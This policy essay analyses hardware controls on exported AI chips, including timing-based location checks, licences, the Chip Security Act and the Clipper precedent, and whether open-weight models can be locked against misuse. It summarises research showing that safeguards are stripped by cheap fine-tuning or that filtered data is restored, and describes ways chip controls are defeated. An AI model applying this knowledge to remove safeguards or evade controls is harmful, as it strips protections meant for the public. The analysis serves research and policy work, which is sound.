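Two reports from January 2024 developed the stronger controls. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS proposed a secure module on each chip that could enforce an operating licence, and noted that leading chips already had many of the necessary features. Those features would need hardening against owners determined to defeat them. The RAND Corporation described "offline licensing", in which the chip tracks its own use and the maker issues a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of further use. The chip checks the signature and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out, and a smuggled chip would get no new licence. RAND also described a "fixed set", a limit on which other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed, so that a buyer could not combine many small orders into one supercomputer.

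Remote disabling could let the maker or a government stop a chip at once by sending a command. According to Reuters, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill in 2025 to keep unlicensed chips from booting up and to track them.

An expiring licence is harder to escape than remote disabling. A smuggler can block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip, but a chip that needs a licence stops working unless the licence is renewed. Smart gun makers faced the same choice when they decided whether a gun with a dead battery should fire or lock.

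| Control | What happens to a smuggled chip kept offline | Worst error for an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or signed statement | An inspector may find it missing | A miscount and an investigation |
| Location verification | It keeps working, but its silence is a warning | A report that the chip may be missing |
| Usage reporting | It keeps working, but the reports stop | A false accusation or a leaked trade secret |
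| Expiring licence | It stops when the licence runs out | An idle data centre |
| Remote disabling | It keeps working | An idle data centre, possibly because of a hacker |

### How timing locates a chip

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and returns the signed number. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare an answer in advance.

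Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 km. It is normally much closer, because cables bend and the equipment at both ends takes time. A smuggler could use a chain of radio links, which are faster than fibre, to keep the chip farther away, but the speed of light limits the distance to about 1,500 km.

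If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip isn't in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Bangkok, which is only about 800 km from China's southern border, would need a shorter limit of about 5 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal couldn't make the round trip in that time if the chip were more than 750 km away.

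Someone trying to fool a location check based on response time can delay a chip's reply but can't shorten the signal's travel time. If a server in Singapore checks a chip smuggled into Shenzhen, the holder can wait before replying to make the chip seem as far away as Europe, but can't make it seem to be in Singapore. The owner should therefore have to prove that a chip is near an approved place, because the server could never prove that it is in China if the owner delayed its replies.

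An honest owner with a slow connection can also fail the test, but the server can repeat the request and keep the fastest reply. If congestion delays half of all replies at random, the chance that ten in a row are late is about one in a thousand. Repetition therefore helps honest owners without helping smugglers. By contrast, repeated attempts help people evade software that looks for gun parts in 3D printer files.

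The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a data centre or a nearby warehouse.

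Supporters say the method already works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the idea, says that prototypes run on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Dorsey (2026) also mentions demonstrations on H100s in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). These are good reasons to believe that the timing works, but they can't show how the method would fare against a smuggler, because Alphabet has no reason to deceive its own system and the chip owners in the tests were cooperative.

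Even a perfect location check would miss the growing problem of remote use. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass a location check because they are where they should be. To catch remote users, a government has to make data centres check their customers, and the Commerce Department has recently introduced rules on remote access.

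### How hard would the controls be to remove?

Nvidia has already tried a built-in use restriction on chips, and it did not last long. In February 2021 it released a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 3060, that was meant to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company wanted to keep miners from buying up the supply. It said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so users could not remove the limit. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted it. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

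That limit had to detect mining from the pattern of calculations, which is harder than answering a signed question from a server. A location check depends mainly on keeping the chip's key secret. If a smuggler can copy the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can answer the server in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

Modern AI chips have some protection, since they hold keys that software normally can't read and accept only firmware signed by the maker at start-up. But an owner with physical access can attempt more than a remote hacker. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described an attack, TEE.fail, in which they attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from a supposedly protected part of Intel processors. Those were not AI chips, but the attack shows how much physical access can weaken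 a guarantee that depends on a secret key.

James Petrie and colleagues proposed a tougher design in 2025, in which a separate processor monitors how the AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that detects and responds to tampering. This would protect the controls better, but it needs new hardware, so it can't help with chips that smugglers already have.

Whether removing a control is profitable depends on whether the cost is incurred once or for every chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smuggler has 10,000 chips and gets $10,000 more than the legal price for each. A software trick that costs $5 million to develop would add only $500 per chip, so the smuggler would buy it. But suppose instead that each chip costs $30,000, and a laboratory has to open every one and ruins one in three. For each chip that works, the smuggler loses half a chip, or $15,000. That is more than the $10,000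 premium, so the smuggler would lose money even before paying the laboratory.

A control needs to make every chip expensive to alter, not just the first one. The iP1 failed badly because any owner could defeat its lock with $15 of magnets.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a mandate since May 2025, when members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, is a version that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would proceed in stages:

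1. On the day the act becomes law, the Secretary of Commerce starts assessing which security mechanisms would work and what they would cost.
2. Within 210 days, the secretary reports to Congress, including on whether to relax export controls for chips that have the mechanisms.
3. Within 270 days, the secretary publishes draft rules.
4. Within a year, the final rules require a mechanism on every covered AI chip exported to a foreign country or transferred within one.

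If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, the rules would be due by the end of 2027.

The secretary could choose among on-site audits, signed statements from trusted companies, timing checks through software or firmware, and any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The choice could vary by region and company. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, the owner would get reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone had to report it. A false rejection would therefore lead to paperwork without stopping the chip.

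A second assessment would be due within two years and repeated annually for three more. It would have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips or getting round the protections "at scale". That is the right thing to estimate, but the estimate isn't due until a year after the first rules. The secretary could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment so, assuming the same dates, the first upgrade might come as late as the end of 2030.

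The secretary could also waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers haven't dealt with a large enough supply of uncontrolled foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The act's last important provision limits how the act may be interpreted. Nothing in the act directs the secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States.

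These clauses are weaker than a ban. They mean the act can't be read as requiring the government to install a kill switch, but they don't limit the secretary's other enforcement powers, and the later assessments must consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use". A suspicious foreign buyer could reasonably see this as a path to stronger controls.

It isn't yet clear whether the limits will survive. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December Scott had given the last approval needed to add three chip bills to the defence package, and that the text was still to come. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law.

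### Who supports it and who objects

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act argue that chip exports should come with some proof of where the chips end up. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast wants confidence that the chips don't reach the Chinese military. Huizenga describes the act as a way to spread good security practices that some companies already follow.

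The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued that the government should wait until the technology had been validated on a global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies could test the technology on that scale only by deploying it. The fund is right about the logic, but a gradual start in a few countries, which the bill's June text would allow, would answer some of the industry's concern.

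Nvidia reportedly takes a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises an interview with Foster from 12 November. Foster said Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster sponsors the bill and this is his recollection, so it would be weak evidence alone, but Nvidia's own product makes it believable.

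That product is Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that Nvidia introduced in December 2025. At first Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia presented the software as a tool against smuggling and announced that it would be required for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, a figure below CNAS's middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 alone. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

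*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Huang was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. Huang had previously said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The threat of a law seems to have led Nvidia, within a few weeks, to make a change that customers had not asked for in a year.

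Nvidia still rejects kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way to control a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He accepted features such as remote wiping on a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. That distinction is useful, but Fleet Intelligence is now less clearly optional, because a neocloud that can't get chips without the software can't realistically refuse it.

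Reber wrote days after China had raised the same issue. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied having any backdoor. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted those companies to use Chinese chips, but the American proposals gave them a respectable reason. The proposals did this damage before Congress had passed any of them, just as the possibility of a ban in New Jersey did damage long before any ban took effect.

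Some critics think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the LessWrong forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspector is coming can borrow chips or hide evidence. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long for such a fast-moving technology, and notes that audits are only one of several options.

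Rehman was reading the March version, and one change since then strengthens the complaint. The March text required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only as far as is consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, so a department that recommended little would need to require only a little. The objection about inspections is also sound, but a rule could fix the problem by calling for surprise visits, which the June text does not prevent.

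### The Clipper chip

Reber's main example of a failed backdoor was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy split between two agencies. With a court order, investigators could combine the halves and listen to the calls.

With each call, the chip sent a short block of data identifying which key the government would need to fetch, and the chip at the other end would not decrypt anything without a valid-looking block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the validity check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then have strong encryption that the government could not decrypt.

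Buyers could choose other encryption, and almost nobody outside the government wanted a phone that American officials could tap. Foreign customers had even less reason to want one. By 1996 the project was effectively dead.

Blaze's attack on Clipper let owners switch off a control that somebody else had put in their device. People often cite Clipper to show that criminals will find any backdoor, but the attack did not let anyone eavesdrop, so it is better evidence about tamper resistance. A more recent case supports Reber's warning more directly. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance.

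Location verification also gives the government much less than Clipper did. Confirming that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore reveals nothing about the data on the chip and provides no way to shut it down. The Clipper comparison is therefore a weak argument against location checks but a strong one against remote disabling, where a stolen key could let an attacker shut down a hospital's computers or a whole cloud company.

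The commercial lesson of the Clipper chip does carry over to location checks. Foreign buyers cared less about the chip's design than about the U.S. government wanting it in the products.

### How New Jersey's experience applies

A chip mandate would avoid the worst mistake in New Jersey's 2002 law, the trigger clause. The Chip Security Act's deadlines would run from the day it became law, and its duties would apply to every exporter at once, so no company could delay the requirements by holding back a product.

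The act still gives a company some reason to keep quiet about whether tracking works. The first rules can use only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so proof that tracking works strengthens the case for requiring it. Nvidia's early refusal to say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling is consistent with that incentive, though the company may not have known. Now that Nvidia has offered the software as an answer to smuggling, it will find it hard to argue that no technique is feasible.

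Chips also have few suppliers. Nvidia dominates the market, AMD is a distant competitor, and most of the other important American designs come from cloud companies that mainly keep the chips for their own use. A regulator could meet with all of these companies at once, which would be impossible with the makers of guns or 3D printers.

The stock of chips in use also changes quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling about every ten months. Suppose, more cautiously, that the total abroad doubles every year, that every new exported chip has a location check, and that nobody retires an old one. After *n* years, the share of computing power with the check is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or half after one year and seven-eighths after three. Under the comparable assumptions for guns, smart guns would take 27 years to make up half the stock.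 Since the check can be software, an update could also reach some of the chips already in use, as DJI's geofencing updates did with drones.

Those who would bear the burden are mostly foreign companies, which can't vote in American elections and so are in a weaker political position than American drivers or gun owners. Some might like a location check, because it would let them detect the theft of a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

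The government could also offer them something in return. RAND's 2024 paper considered built-in controls as a condition for exporting chips that the rules would otherwise block, and the June text includes a request for recommendations along those lines. This resembles the alcohol interlock, which has lasted partly because it lets a convicted driver keep driving. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia would have a reason to want a location check if accepting it meant getting better chips.

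Foreign substitutes are the biggest weakness of controls built into AI chips. A New Jersey buyer who disliked smart guns could buy an ordinary handgun from the same shop, and a foreign buyer who dislikes tracked American chips can increasingly turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei's chips have been less capable and hard to get in large numbers, so most buyers who have a choice still prefer Nvidia's. The United States can therefore impose some conditions, but each one makes Huawei's chips slightly more attractive. The act's waiver is meant for when the conditions start driving buyers away, but by then the lost customers may be hard to win back.

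Distrust makes this worse. Beijing has continued to object to the American bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Beijing's complaint when Congress moved to put them in the defence bill in July 2026. Buyers in friendlier countries may notice that the rules would not apply to chips in the United States. There is a good reason for this, since an export rule doesn't need to track chips that never leave the country, but it may not reassure those buyers. Gun owners were not persuaded by the equally good reason for exempting the police from smart gun mandates.

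A location check places little burden on an honest owner, and the chip still works if the check fails. An expiring licence would stop more smuggling, but it would also make every foreign data centre depend on renewals from the United States, which could withhold them in a trade dispute and shut the data centre down. A government that wants foreign companies to keep buying American chips therefore has good reason to start with the location check and to promise, in firmer terms than the June text, not to turn it into a kill switch later.

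## Can openly released AI models be locked against misuse?

A downloaded AI model runs without its developer, whereas the buyer of an AI chip may still depend on the chip's maker for software. Like the owner of a smart gun, the model's user has the whole product and can work on it unobserved for as long as they like. They can leave out the classifiers that guard hosted models, so any lock has to be in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, which the user can also change.

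*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer that learns of such misuse can't recall the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, was soon getting more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using those copies.

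### What an unlocked copy costs each user

Plore needed $15 worth of magnets to fire an iP1 without its watch. A thousand thieves with a thousand iP1s would need a thousand sets of magnets. With a model, one person does the work and everybody else downloads the result. If the alteration costs *F* dollars, *n* people use the altered model, and each spends *d* dollars getting a copy to run, then:

cost per user = *F* / *n* + *d*

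The figures for models below are invented, with *d* set at $5:

| What people unlock | One-off cost (*F*) | Users (*n*) | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart pistols | None | Any number | $15 |
| A model with a weak lock | $100 | 10,000 | $5.01 |
| A model with a lock 20 times as costly to remove | $2,000 | 10,000 | $5.20 |
| A model with a lock 10,000 times as costly to remove | $1 million | 10,000 | $105 |
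| The same model with more users | $1 million | 1 million | $6 |

Making the lock 20 times as costly to remove adds 19 cents per user. A pistol's lock does some good if it stops most thieves, but a model's lock fails if even one person removes it and shares the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They point out that unskilled users don't have to alter the model themselves, because a professional team can do it and publish an unsafe version.

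The cost of running a model can limit misuse more than the lock does. The largest open models need several expensive chips, and eight chips at $4 an hour each cost $32 an hour. Model-sharing sites can also delete altered copies to make them harder to find, although Casper and colleagues say these sites struggle to identify such copies reliably.

### Training a model to resist change

Researchers usually measure a lock by how much further training it withstands. In one training step, a computer processes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance as the fewest steps an attacker needs to reduce the average error on the forbidden material to a chosen level. If the error never falls that far, the resistance is infinite. The result depends on both the level and the attack,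 so a weak attack can make a poor lock look strong.

In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, described one of the first serious attempts at such a lock. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's own training. It then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack goes badly. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise

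*a* × (the attacker's success after a simulated attack) + *b* × (the damage to ordinary ability)

where *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. Without the second part, the developer could get perfect resistance by filling the model with random numbers, but it would be useless. The team tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps with ordinary ability largely intact.

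TAR did worse in later tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparison, partly because two earlier evaluations had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. More generally, Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Smart guns also tended to perform best when their makers tested them.

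The broadest re-evaluation, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, including TAR. It scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing compliance. To exclude models that were no longer useful, it counted only those that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general test. The worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. These were mostly small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), but nothing in the results suggests that any of the added defences would hold against a determined person.

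Unlearning tries to erase a model's knowledge of a subject after the main training, rather than making the model refuse. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and researchers have undone leading methods with as few as ten training examples.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes a huge collection of text. They searched that text for terms linked to biological threats, and their stricter filter discarded every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the total. In a looser version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents, which added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

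They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words), more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests.

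The lock looks weaker when measured by the cost of removing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text to train on could undo the filter in about ten hours on one advanced chip, for roughly $50.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text needed to retrain a filtered model may be the real obstacle, since the harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. But people can copy a dataset as easily as a model, so this is a one-off cost, and spread over 10,000 users it comes to $20 each. A better reason for hope is that few people would want to do the work. Many people remove a model's refusals for fairly innocent reasons, such as writing violent fiction, and share the results, but hardly anyone has an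 innocent reason to collect dangerous biology texts, retrain a model on them and publish it. A filter may therefore last longer in practice than the cost of defeating it suggests, though a single group could still defeat it for everyone.

Filtering also has gaps that more filtering won't close. If a user gives a filtered model a scientific paper, the model can use its contents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the paper probably needs the model less. That is fair for a simple fact, but less so for a long project in which the model does the reasoning. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to write abuse. In cybersecurity, the skills for attack and defence overlap so much that it isn't clear what a developer should remove.

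The best results of 2026 show progress, but there is still far to go. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. That shows how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, but not how hard it would be to add later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) retrained models of about 1 billion parameters on medical text. The token-filtered model needed only about twice as much text as the document-filtered one.

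Glarou and Jaggi's own method did much better. It trains the model on filtered text as usual, but every 50 steps it adds a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after unlearning. The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The model's ability with general text hardly changed, although it lost some knowledge of biology as well as medicine.

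Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack takes very little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the attack needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 chip can do that in about 40 seconds, which costs four or five cents at $4 an hour. Larger models would cost more to retrain, and the advantage might keep growing with size, but the best open models are hundreds of times larger than any in this experiment.

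Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. Further training on the missing data restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. This result matters because some developers have cited filtering as a reason why it is safe to release weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

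| Defence | Best evidence of resistance | Cost to ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | Hundreds of steps in its inventors' tests, but it failed in TamperBench | Less fluency and weaker unrelated abilities in outside tests |
| Unlearning | From ten examples to several hundred steps | Some loss in neighbouring subjects |
| Filtering the training data | Up to 10,000 steps, or about $50 if the attacker has the data | None found on unrelated tests |
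| Filtering plus suppression in pretraining | 20 times as much text as filtering alone, in a small model | Little in general, more in biology |

### Keeping some of the model back

The surest way to stop people altering the weights is not to publish them. A developer can instead host the model, which allows it to refuse requests and monitor use without making the model less capable. But users then can't run the model privately or modify it, and the developer still has to protect the weights from theft.

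Developers can also publish in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered it over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders time to fix what the model can break. It also lets the developer change its mind, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

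A newer idea would let a developer publish most of a model and withhold the risky part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that the developer can remove the parts containing a dual-use ability, one with both good and harmful uses. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing those parts worked about as well as filtering the training data. A developer could release the reduced model to everyone and host the full one for vetted users, such as virologists. As with a filtered model, someone with the right data could probably teach the public version the missing subject.

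### Assuming the lock will fail

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers instead assumed that somebody would remove its safeguards and asked how much harm the altered model could add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers acted as that attacker, making a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

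OpenAI then tested whether the altered gpt-oss reached its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model did slightly better than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below that level, on one biology test and worse on the others. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

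The researchers also judged gpt-oss against open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The researchers had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

This test is more useful than counting training steps because it measures the harm a lock is supposed to prevent. It can also show that a filter has failed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

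The margin was thin, though. OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Casper and colleagues put open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer that keeps running this test will eventually get a result that means it shouldn't release the model. The test protects people only if the developer then acts on that result, which may mean giving up a model that cost many millions to train.

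Comparing each new release with existing open models can let risk accumulate. If each release may be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, the risk could be 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the accumulated change as well as the change from the latest release.

Other developers were slow to copy OpenAI. Casper and colleagues checked the reports on ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025 and found that only the gpt-oss report described a test of this kind. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

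In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab said it had tested its open model Inkling with its own evaluations, with four outside organisations, and with a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst abilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It adds that matching those models isn't enough by itself, because a new model might make the same abilities easier to use. In November Tse and colleagues went further and called worst-case tests a necessary step before any open release of a model near the frontier. Z.AI's co-authorship is significant because its own GLM-4.5 was one of the nine models whose reports mentioned no such test.

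### The case for open release

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A developer can adapt one to a language that large companies ignore. Some research on how models work, including research on safeguards, requires direct access to the weights. TamperBench, for example, would have been impossible without open models.

Open models also protect their users from the provider. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, its customers could only wait or switch. Nobody else can shut down a copy on a user's own machine. A security researcher whose legitimate work keeps setting off a hosted model's classifiers can use an open model instead. Open weights also keep a few companies and governments from deciding alone what AI may do and who may use it. This is a good argument, and gun owners who distrust remote controls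 would recognise it.

The argument for releasing models without locks is strongest for the great majority of models, which can't do much harm that people couldn't do already. A lock on those is hardly worth adding. The argument is weaker for a model that would give novices real help with a weapon, because the benefits of openness don't depend on releasing that ability. Cybersecurity is the hardest case. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a capable open model could help defenders patch flaws and help attackers exploit them faster, and it is uncertain which effect would be larger.

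### What could a law require?

The EU's AI Act doesn't require models to have a lock that nobody can remove. It exempts providers of open models from some documentation if they publish the weights under a free licence, with information about the model's design and use, but they must still follow copyright rules and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, whose providers must meet extra duties whether or not the weights are open.

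A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from versions altered by others. The original developer would have stayed responsible for an altered version unless the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, so the bill would have set a very demanding standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and California passed the milder SB 53 a year later.

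A law could require open models to be "reasonably resistant" to tampering, as New Jersey does for smart guns. If the regulator assumed an attacker with a $1 million budget, no lock described here would pass, and the law would effectively ban open release. If it assumed a $50 budget, some filtered models might pass, but they would protect very few people.

If a rule made American open models worse, or stopped companies from publishing them, American users could turn to Chinese ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), which covers an investigation by two House committees, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, already use Chinese open models for work such as customer assistance and coding. The committees' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that companies choose these models because they are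 cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price and performance the market wants. Such a rule would widen that gap.

The two chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). These proposals address the danger that a Chinese model may be insecure or make companies dependent on China. They would do little about misuse, because a criminal can download a Chinese model whether or not a company like Airbnb is allowed to use one. A strong American model would help only if its developer tested it more carefully than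 rivals tested theirs, and customers still preferred it.

Requiring developers to run a worst-case test and publish the result would be more practical than requiring them to build a lock. Developers already know how to comply, and the test can be lighter for weaker models, as Tse and colleagues suggest. A small company couldn't afford OpenAI's version, but a government institute could run the test for it. A developer abroad could still ignore the requirement, and a regulator that learned of a dangerous release too late could fine the company but couldn't recover the copies.

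## Where does the comparison between guns and AI fail?

Opponents of a law requiring smart guns would challenge it in court under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Opponents of a law requiring AI safeguards would probably sue too, but the US Constitution has no comparable protection for chips or models, so they would mostly have to argue that the law restricts speech, which the First Amendment protects.

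### A smart gun mandate in court

New Jersey's ban never took effect, so no court ruled on it. Any future case would start from *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. The District had banned handguns and required owners to keep their other guns unloaded and either disassembled or trigger-locked. The Court struck down both rules because they prevented people from defending themselves at home.

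Lujan (2018), in *Half-Cocked*, argued that a smart gun mandate would fail for a similar reason, since a gun that doesn't recognise its owner in an emergency is as useless as one in a locked box. Lujan borrowed a test from abortion law, under which a rule is invalid if it puts a "substantial obstacle" in the way of people exercising a right. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court used this test to strike down a rule requiring married women to notify their husbands before an abortion, although the rule might have affected only 1% of women seeking abortions. By the same reasoning, a smart gun mandate could be invalid even if it made handguns unaffordable for only a few buyers. But Lujan's headline cost of $205 billion is misleading, because it is the price of replacing all 114 million handguns then in private hands, which a rule on new sales would not require.

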